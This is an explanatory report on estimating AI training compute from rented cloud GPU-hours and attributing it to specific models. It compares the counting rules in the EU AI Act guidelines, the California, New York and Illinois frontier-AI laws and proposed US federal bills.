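# Attributing Rented Compute to a Specific AI Model's Training

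## Training compute and the cloud account

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train an AI model. The EU's AI Act and several US state laws impose extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, on developers of models whose training compute passes a threshold (10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California). A regulator therefore needs a total for each model. But many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which bills the company as a whole. The provider usually charges by the GPU-hour, which is one accelerator chip rented for one hour (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of accelerator). An hour costs the same whether the chip trained a flagship model, ran a failed experiment or answered customers' questions.

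AI companies' compute bills are large and combine many uses. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for AI companies to publish how they divide their compute. In its example disclosure, 64% goes to research to make models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer traffic that later feeds back into training, 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. Anthropic has released some actual shares, including about 6% of its research compute for safety work in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research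 Compute in July* (2026). These percentages divide compute by purpose, not by model. The 64% may include the training of several models and many experiments that led to no model.

### FLOP, weights and checkpoints

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. FLOP measures the total number of operations, but people often confuse it with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the unit chip makers use for speed. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. The Nvidia H100, a widely rented chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. At half that speed, it performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 5.6 million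 H100-hours.

A model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those numbers at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints often, partly so that a run can resume from the last one after a hardware failure. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every 30 minutes, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Each stage of development after the first large run also starts from a checkpoint that an earlier stage produced.

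### The stages of development

Researchers usually begin work on a new model by training many small ones, each for hours or days, to compare designs and data mixtures and to predict how a larger model would perform. These are complete training runs, and they use chips in the same way as the full-size run.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. For each batch of text, the chips run a forward pass to make the predictions and a backward pass to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, then update the weights. Thousands of chips do this in sync, usually for two to four months. Meta used 16,384 H100s for its Llama 3.1 405B model. Continued pre-training repeats these operations on new data, starting from an existing checkpoint, for instance to add a language or prepare the model for longer documents.

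Fine-tuning uses the same forward and backward passes as pre-training, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama's 405B model took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1% of its pre-training compute.

Reinforcement learning adds a step before the weights are adjusted. The model generates rollouts, meaning answers or sequences of actions, and a program or another model scores them. The chips then run the passes that adjust the weights towards whatever scored well. A single reinforcement-learning job therefore includes both generation and training, which can alternate on the same machines or run on separate groups of machines.

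In evaluation, the developer runs the model on test questions, and in serving, also called inference, the model answers users. Both use only forward passes, which leave the weights unchanged. One answer takes very little compute, but the total for a widely used system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. If a developer trains and serves from the same account, most of the bill may be unrelated to training.

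### Counting from the hardware

There are two basic ways to arrive at a FLOP total. The first starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the job achieves.

The European Commission (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include a worked example for a language model whose developer reported 370,000 H100-hours. GPU-hours already combine N and L, so multiplying by 3,600 seconds per hour gives 1.33 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. At full speed, 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, that would be 1.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes, it is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10²³). If the number of chips changed during the run, the same calculation applies to each period and the results are added.

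The bill gives N × L, and the chip's data sheet gives H. The data sheet lists different speeds for different numerical precisions. Chips typically run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so using the wrong figure can put the total out by a factor of two. Utilisation is the least certain term. It measures arithmetic, and a chip can be busy for a whole hour while doing little arithmetic, because it is waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models. Over that range, the same 370,000 hours could correspond to between 2.6 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation can also differ widely between different kinds of jobs on one account.

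### Counting from the model

The second method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the training itself requires:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That would take about 42,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 50% utilisation.

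The 6 comes from the passes described above. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts this pair as two FLOP, to match the way chip makers report speed. A forward pass therefore takes about 2 × P FLOP per token. The backward pass takes 4 × P because it does two rounds of work, each about the size of the forward pass. The first finds how the error depends on each weight, and the second carries the error back to the previous layer. Together, the forward and backward passes use about 6 × P FLOP per token. If the developer freezes part of the model, the chips skip the first backward round for that part, and each frozen weight uses 4 FLOP per token instead of 6.

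Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is about 2 × P FLOP, a third of what training on a token takes. If the model in the example had generated 3.3 trillion tokens, its chips would have performed 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. The gap is often narrower in GPU-hours than in operations, because generation tends to use chips less fully.

For a mixture-of-experts model, P should include only the parameters that are active for each token. Such a model divides some of its layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token. For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, on 10 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold. The European Commission defines P as the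 total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is active.

The formula also leaves out attention, which relates each token to the others in the same text and takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. This omission has made little difference for most training so far. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a detailed count. They advise a more detailed calculation if training moves mainly to texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

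In 23 pairs of estimates, the same study found that the two methods differed by an average factor of 1.4, which matters mainly for a model close to a threshold. For someone starting from a cloud account, the bigger difference is in what each method can separate. The hardware count includes everything the chips did, so it rarely misses work, but it cannot show how many FLOP each technique used. The model-based count can give a separate figure for each stage, but it requires parameter and token counts, which are in the developer's training records and not on the cloud bill.

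### Why laws count compute

Training compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards from hardware use without seeing the model's design. It also roughly tracks capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting text. Supporters usually defend it as an easy way for regulators to choose which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of danger.

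The link between training compute and capability has weakened since the EU drafted its AI Act. At that time, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to an essay that Epoch AI wrote with policy staff from Google DeepMind. Other methods now yield large gains with little compute. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48%. Some of the gain came from letting o1-high think for longer. The best guess in the essay is that o1-high started from GPT-4o and that the added reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Anthropic's figures show that its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training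 with OpenAI's* (2026). The same article reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

People who accept this evidence still disagree about the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026 because it says 10²⁶ can miss capable models, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Erben and colleagues had advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because they expected the lower figure to catch more models than regulators could examine. For the accounting, the threshold matters less than what the compute is now used for. As more compute shifts from one long pre-training run to reinforcement learning and the generation of training data, more of the total goes to jobs that mix generation with training, which are harder to distinguish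 from ordinary serving.

### What a developer rents

Cloud providers rent out accelerators in three main forms, and the form affects how closely the hours billed match the computing done. Large training runs usually take place on reserved clusters. The developer commits to a block of connected chips for a fixed term, often months or years, and pays for every hour whether or not the chips are in use. If a developer reserves 1,000 H100s for 30 days, the bill shows 720,000 GPU-hours. If the Commission's 370,000-hour training run took place on that cluster, the other 350,000 hours went to experiments, evaluation, serving or idle time. Applying the hardware formula to all 720,000 hours at 50% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the figure for the run.

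On-demand machines suit smaller and less regular work. The developer starts a machine when it needs one, stops it afterwards and pays by the hour or the second. The bill includes less idle time, and the start and stop times give some clue to when jobs ran. But the bill has only a single line for a machine that may have run a dozen jobs between starting and stopping.

With a managed training service, the developer supplies code and data and chooses a machine type, and the provider's software starts the machines, runs the job and shuts them down. The charge is then for a particular job with a start and an end, which is much closer to what a regulator wants to know. Some managed fine-tuning services charge by the training token instead of the hour. Their bills don't list GPU-hours, so compute has to be calculated as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training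 tokens. A customer fine-tuning another company's model may not know P.

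## What EU and US law says must be counted

A developer who knows the FLOP used by each job on a cloud account must still decide which jobs to count toward the regulated total. The EU has detailed, non-binding guidance on this. The binding definitions in California, New York and Illinois are each only two sentences long and omit most of the activities that the EU guidance covers.

### The EU threshold

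Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is then classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

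These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which alone enforces them, gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A provider can contest the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added to the model. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, and the provider must carry out its duties in the meantime. A total below 10²⁵ FLOP does not guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can designate a model on other grounds. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

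Article 51(2) does not list the activities that count toward the cumulative amount, but Recital 111 gives some guidance. Recitals form the preamble to an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles. Recital 111 covers work meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", and its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Including synthetic data generation extends the count beyond training in the narrow sense, because generating data does not change a model's weights.

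### The Commission's general rule

The European Commission interpreted these provisions in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. Under the general rule in Annex A.1, a provider should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The rule covers future compute because providers have to make their first estimate before training begins. Compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters always counts.

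Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, so providers may read it differently from the Commission's guidelines. But the Commission will base its enforcement on those guidelines, and a provider that counts differently should expect to defend its method. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and practice change, and says its list of exclusions may change. Its website still offered the July 2025 version on 1 May 2026, but anyone preparing a figure should check for a newer one.

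Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model. If a developer releases a model in March, gives it another round of reinforcement learning in June and sells the result under a new name, the June compute is added to the original model's total.

The Commission asks providers whose first estimate is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, so in its view a model can cross the threshold after it has gone on sale. This goes further than recital 111, which mentions only work done before deployment, so a provider could argue that compute used after release does not count.

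Annex A.1 includes two kinds of compute that a provider might otherwise overlook. One is the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is model-generated training data that the public cannot access. The provider must count the forward passes for every sample, even those it rejects. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed the full set to find those 10. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. If the provider keeps a tenth of them, it must still count 2 × 10²³ FLOP, not 2 × 10²².

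The other is compute that the model inherits with existing weights. If a developer starts a new model from an old model's weights, the old model's training compute counts toward the new model's total. The same applies to merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. If two models were trained separately with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, both are below the EU threshold, but a model that merges them has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is above it. This is true even though merging takes almost no compute.

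### What the Commission leaves out

Annex A.1 also lists compute that providers need not count, including compute for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The exemption covers "purely diagnostic" work. If a developer later trains the model on its answers from a test, the test is no longer purely diagnostic, and its compute would count under the general rule.

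Research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans" does not count either. The Commission's examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training techniques and a failed experiment in generating synthetic data, where the developer discards the results. On a cloud bill, such an experiment may look the same as a batch of rejected samples, since both are generated text that never reached the model. The Commission counts the rejected samples because they came from a process that did supply training data. The two examples in the guidelines are not enough to apply this distinction to real experiments and abandoned runs.

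Three exclusions concern other models and their output:

- Compute for generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible does not count, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text.
- In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another. The compute that went into training the parent, the model being imitated, does not count towards the new model.
- Reinforcement learning often relies on auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers. The compute for training them does not count.

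The last two exclusions cover only the compute for training the other model. The compute for running it can fall under the rule on private synthetic data when a parent model writes the training examples.

The remaining exclusion, "recomputation of activations", affects any total that starts from GPU-hours. Activations are intermediate results that the chips produce in the forward pass and need again in the backward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often store only some and have the chips recalculate the rest. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they perform about 8 × P × D operations, of which only 6 × P × D count. A hardware-based estimate that counts every operation would therefore be a third too high. The model-based formula needs no correction because it doesn't include the repeated pass.

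### The narrower measure for smaller models

For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define "training compute" more narrowly, as only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The threshold is also lower. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

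The forward and backward passes of pre-training and fine-tuning clearly belong in the narrower count. Generating synthetic data appears to fall outside it, because it contributes to parameter updates only indirectly, through the data. One model can therefore have two correct totals. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training passes and another 3 × 10²⁴ on generating private data. The narrower total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines require the company to use the cumulative total, both to test whether a model has systemic risk and for models that already do.

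### Accuracy and notification in the EU

Providers may choose their own estimation method, but the figure must be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the reported estimate. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. They count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

An estimate from a cloud bill can easily be off by more than the 30% margin. If a developer knew only that utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%, and assumed 40%, the true figure could be 50% above or below its estimate. To stay within the margin, the developer needs utilisation figures measured on its own jobs, or the parameter and token counts for the model-based method.

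The margin matters most just below the threshold. If a provider reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the report would still be within the permitted error. The guidelines do not tell providers to add the margin before comparing their estimate with 10²⁵, so a provider whose best estimate is slightly below the threshold has no duty to notify under the guidelines. It still has good reason to record how it reached the figure.

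Because providers reserve compute well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission without delay, within two weeks at most. If it does not, they must keep monitoring the total, and the two-week limit runs from the day the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The notification must give the total in FLOP to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself and may impose a fine.

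### California's definition

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the industry's term for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California Legislature passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

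SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models (a category close to the EU's general-purpose models) trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Some chips can also run models in integer (whole-number) arithmetic, and under California's wording developers must count those operations too.

The total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Compute is therefore added up across stages, so a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning is above the threshold, although neither stage exceeds it alone. The law firm Cooley notes this effect in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

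The definition lists no exclusions, and it does not mention synthetic data, experiments, evaluations, reward models or distillation. Whether any of these count depends partly on what "include" means. If it introduces a complete list, a developer can leave out the compute used to generate a private data set, because generating data is neither a training run nor a modification of a model. If it introduces a minimum, as lawyers often read it, that compute could still count as computing power used to train the model. But "original training run" is singular, which suggests it means the run that produced the model's weights, not the smaller trial runs before it.

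"Material" is also undefined. The more natural reading is that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning always count, and only other changes have to be material. But the word "other" implies that both are kinds of material modification, which would let a developer ignore a trivial round of fine-tuning. The compute for a trivial round is usually too small to matter, but the question matters more for a developer that makes many small updates to one model over several years.

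SB 53 also prescribes no counting method and sets no permitted margin of error, and it does not require developers to file the total. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Neither version of the report has to include training compute. The compute total decides whether SB 53 applies, but a developer can keep it on file until the attorney general, who enforces the law, asks about it. Under EU law, by contrast, a provider sends the Commission a number and an explanation.

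These gaps affect few models, because the EU threshold (10²⁵ FLOP) and California's (10²⁶) are a factor of ten apart. A model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and reinforcement learning is above the EU threshold on any reading, and below California's unless the disputed activities used at least as much compute again. Exactly how each activity is counted matters to a developer whose total is close to either threshold, or who uses about as much compute to generate data as to train.

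### New York and Illinois

New York originally chose a different definition. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The first version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose compute cost more than $100 million, as well as models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model. The amendment dropped the cost and distillation tests. Although cost is the one quantity that a cloud bill shows directly, a developer applying the cost test would still have had to work out how much of the bill was for the model, and the answer would have changed with the price of chips. Without the distillation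 test, being distilled from a frontier model no longer makes a small model a frontier model.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's definition, with the same threshold, the same sentence on what the total includes, and the same gaps. New York could fill those gaps through the new office in its Department of Financial Services that will administer the law. Cooley describes the office's power to make rules as broad, whereas California's agency has no similar power. The office could ask for further reporting, and it decides what information large developers must give in the disclosure statement they file with it. New York could therefore become the first state to ask for a compute figure, although the Act does not require it to.

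The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The state's emergency management agency will administer it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). One chamber approved the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before final passage, and that version repeats California's definition of a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary of the signed law, gives the same threshold and describes the total as the original run plus any material modifications. That shorter wording treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples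 of material modifications, which is the narrower of the two readings of the California text.

Illinois differs in requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the engrossed text, the audits start in 2028 and check whether the developer follows its published safety framework and meets its reporting duties. The auditor may see all materials reasonably needed for the audit. The text does not list training compute as something to audit, but an auditor checking that a developer had reported on every frontier model would need to know which of its models had passed 10²⁶ operations.

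The state laws also differ in territorial reach. New York's applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. California's has no such clause, and Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* takes the broader view that all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. If so, such a developer needs a figure for the US thresholds wherever it rents its chips.

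### Federal rules and bills

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from federal policy. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train, but it did not specify which computing counted as training. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. Earlier that month, under Biden, the department had issued the AI Diffusion rule, which used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for controlling exports of the weights of closed models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Crowell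 & Moring, a more recent order by the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models that has no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of three frontier AI bills now before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to a legislative tracking site's entry, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts the original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the states do. It also counts any "other substantial modification", where the states use "material". The sponsors' summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*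 (2026), shortens this to the original run and any later substantial modification. If courts took "substantial" to mean large, the federal total could leave out modifications that the states count. Trahan has since released a revised bill.

The other two bills are newer. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined one on 19 November 2026 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). By 4 December it had become a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had put forward the MONITOR Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before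 release, and SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have to meet both federal and state definitions. SAFE could also require a different kind of accounting. Hashim and colleagues report that it would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include compute. A limit on all the compute a company uses for development could cover experiments and failed runs that do not belong in any single model's total.

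### California's review of its definition

California may change its definition of "frontier model" before Congress acts. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update that definition and those of two related terms for developers. The department reports to the Legislature, which would have to amend the law. The department said it would review only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026.

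The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated that determination is, whether people outside the company can verify it, and what thresholds appear in international standards and federal rules. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. If the FRONTIER Act became law, it could therefore lead California to reconsider the word "material".

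A rule that counted only the pre-training run would be simple to apply in advance, but it would miss reinforcement learning, which takes a growing share of compute. A rule that counted every GPU-hour on an account would be easier to check from outside, because the cloud provider keeps its own record of those hours. But it would also count compute used for customer traffic and unrelated models, and a developer could lower its total by spreading work over several accounts. The EU's rule more closely tracks the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities than either of these, but applying it requires facts that only the developer is likely to know, such as whether a batch of generated text ended up in the training data.

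Only a handful of models had exceeded 10²⁶ operations when Illinois passed its law, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models above it, but it would still be unclear which activities count toward it.

### Activities and laws compared

The EU column in the table applies the Commission's guidelines to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. California, New York and Illinois share a column because their definitions match. The last column covers the definition in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which is not law. "Silent" means that a text neither names nor excludes the activity.

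| Activity | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training run | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Continued pre-training by the same developer | Counted | Counted if a "material" modification | Counted if a "substantial" modification |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
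| Merging the weights of several models | Training compute of the merged weights counted | Silent | Silent |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including rejected samples | Silent | Silent |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Excluded | Silent | Silent |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Excluded | Silent | Silent |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Excluded | Silent | Silent |
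| Experiments that yield only lessons for people | Excluded | Silent | Silent |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Silent | Silent |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Excluded | Silent | Silent |
| Serving customers | Silent, but outside the general rule unless it adds to the model's capabilities | Silent | Silent |

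## Tracing the runs that lead to the released model

Cloud accounts record jobs rather than models, so a developer checking a model against a legal threshold needs the model's lineage, the chain of checkpoints and training runs that led to the released weights. The simplest way to find it is to draw a graph in which each point is a checkpoint and each arrow is a training run, drawn from the checkpoint it loaded to the checkpoint it saved.

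### Walking back from the released weights

The developer starts with the exact weights that customers use and finds the run that saved them. It then looks up which checkpoint that run loaded, finds the run that saved that checkpoint, and repeats this until it reaches a run that started from random weights. These links come from the developer's run register, which records each job's input checkpoint, output checkpoint and purpose, because a cloud bill does not show them.

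Each arrow needs a FLOP figure, calculated from either the hardware or the parameter and token counts. The lineage total is the sum of these figures along the path back from the released model, counting each arrow once. It excludes serving, evaluation and discarded branches because they are not on that path.

Sometimes only part of a run leads to the released model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, but starts the later stages from the checkpoint saved at 10 trillion. The released weights come from only the first 10 trillion tokens of that run, which took 6 × 10²⁴ of the full run's 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

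The graph can also include runs outside the account. The EU guidelines treat work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own, so a contractor's fine-tuning run on the model belongs on the graph even if the contractor rented the machines. Because the graph follows weights, it misses jobs that generate private synthetic data, which save text rather than a checkpoint. Under the EU rules, the developer has to add those jobs separately.

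### One base model, three products

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and makes three products from it. The table gives the compute behind each one, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | Base run | Later training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Coding model | 8.0 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Translation model | 8.0 | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| Sum of the three totals | 24.0 | 3.1 | 27.1 |
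| Compute the account actually used | 8.0 | 3.1 | 11.1 |

The base run counts in full toward each product because each product's weights went through all of it. Splitting it three ways would give the chat assistant only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Launching a fourth product would also lower the totals of the other three, even though those products hadn't changed.

An auditor therefore cannot check the bill against the sum of several models' totals, because that sum includes 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that no chip performed. The auditor has to count each run once, which gives 1.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

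### What counts as one model in the EU

The table treats the three products as separate models, but EU regulators may consider them one model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), strongly states that the provider's own later work is never a new model and that only another company's modifications can create one.

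How this affects the total is less clear. If the three products are one model, its cumulative compute could be all the compute used for the family, 1.11 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵, though no single product exceeds it. The guidelines tell providers to count compute that contributed to "the model's capabilities", but they don't discuss products that branch from the same base.

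The family total fits the wording better, but separate totals better fit the purpose of the threshold, because compute is meant to indicate capability and nobody can use a set of weights that took more than 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce. A provider in this position should probably calculate both figures and notify the Commission if either is above the threshold. It can argue in the notification that the model is not among the most advanced, but it risks a fine if it wrongly fails to notify.

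A product family often contains several models. If a company pre-trains small, medium and large models from scratch and sells them under one name, each has its own large pre-training run and its own graph. A compressed copy of the large model is different because its weights derive from the large model's. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that smaller variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger models they came from did.

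### A model updated for years

The EU total for a model can only rise as its provider keeps updating it. A model that starts at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and receives another 4 × 10²³ of reinforcement learning every quarter will reach 1.02 × 10²⁵ after two years. It will then have crossed the threshold, although each update adds less than 6% of the original figure.

That sum assumes each update starts from the previous one. A provider can instead train each update from the original base. Tracing back from the newest weights then leads only to the base run and the latest update, which total 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the Commission counts the whole lifecycle, the seven earlier updates still belong to the model, and the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP whether updates start from the base or from each other. Erben and colleagues warned that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

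The European Commission's broad unit also affects deadlines, because the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 to their entire lifecycle. A provider that keeps updating a base model it released in July 2025 therefore appears to keep the later deadline for the updates. A competitor that pre-trained and released a new model in September 2025 does not get that deadline. The first provider must in turn keep one set of technical documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle.

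### California's "preceding foundation model"

California's law, SB 53, fits the graph better. The enacted text, listed in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refers to changes that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". That phrase implies that a modified model is a separate model derived from an earlier one.

If every figure in the three-product example were ten times larger, the products' separate totals would be 9.0, 9.5 and 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all below California's threshold of 10²⁶, but the family total would be 1.11 × 10²⁶, which exceeds it. Separate totals are the more natural reading, because the threshold concerns the computing power used to train a particular model, and the chat assistant's fine-tuning did nothing to train the coding model. A lawyer could still argue for the family total on the grounds that the base model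 precedes the coding model and the assistant's fine-tuning is a change to that base.

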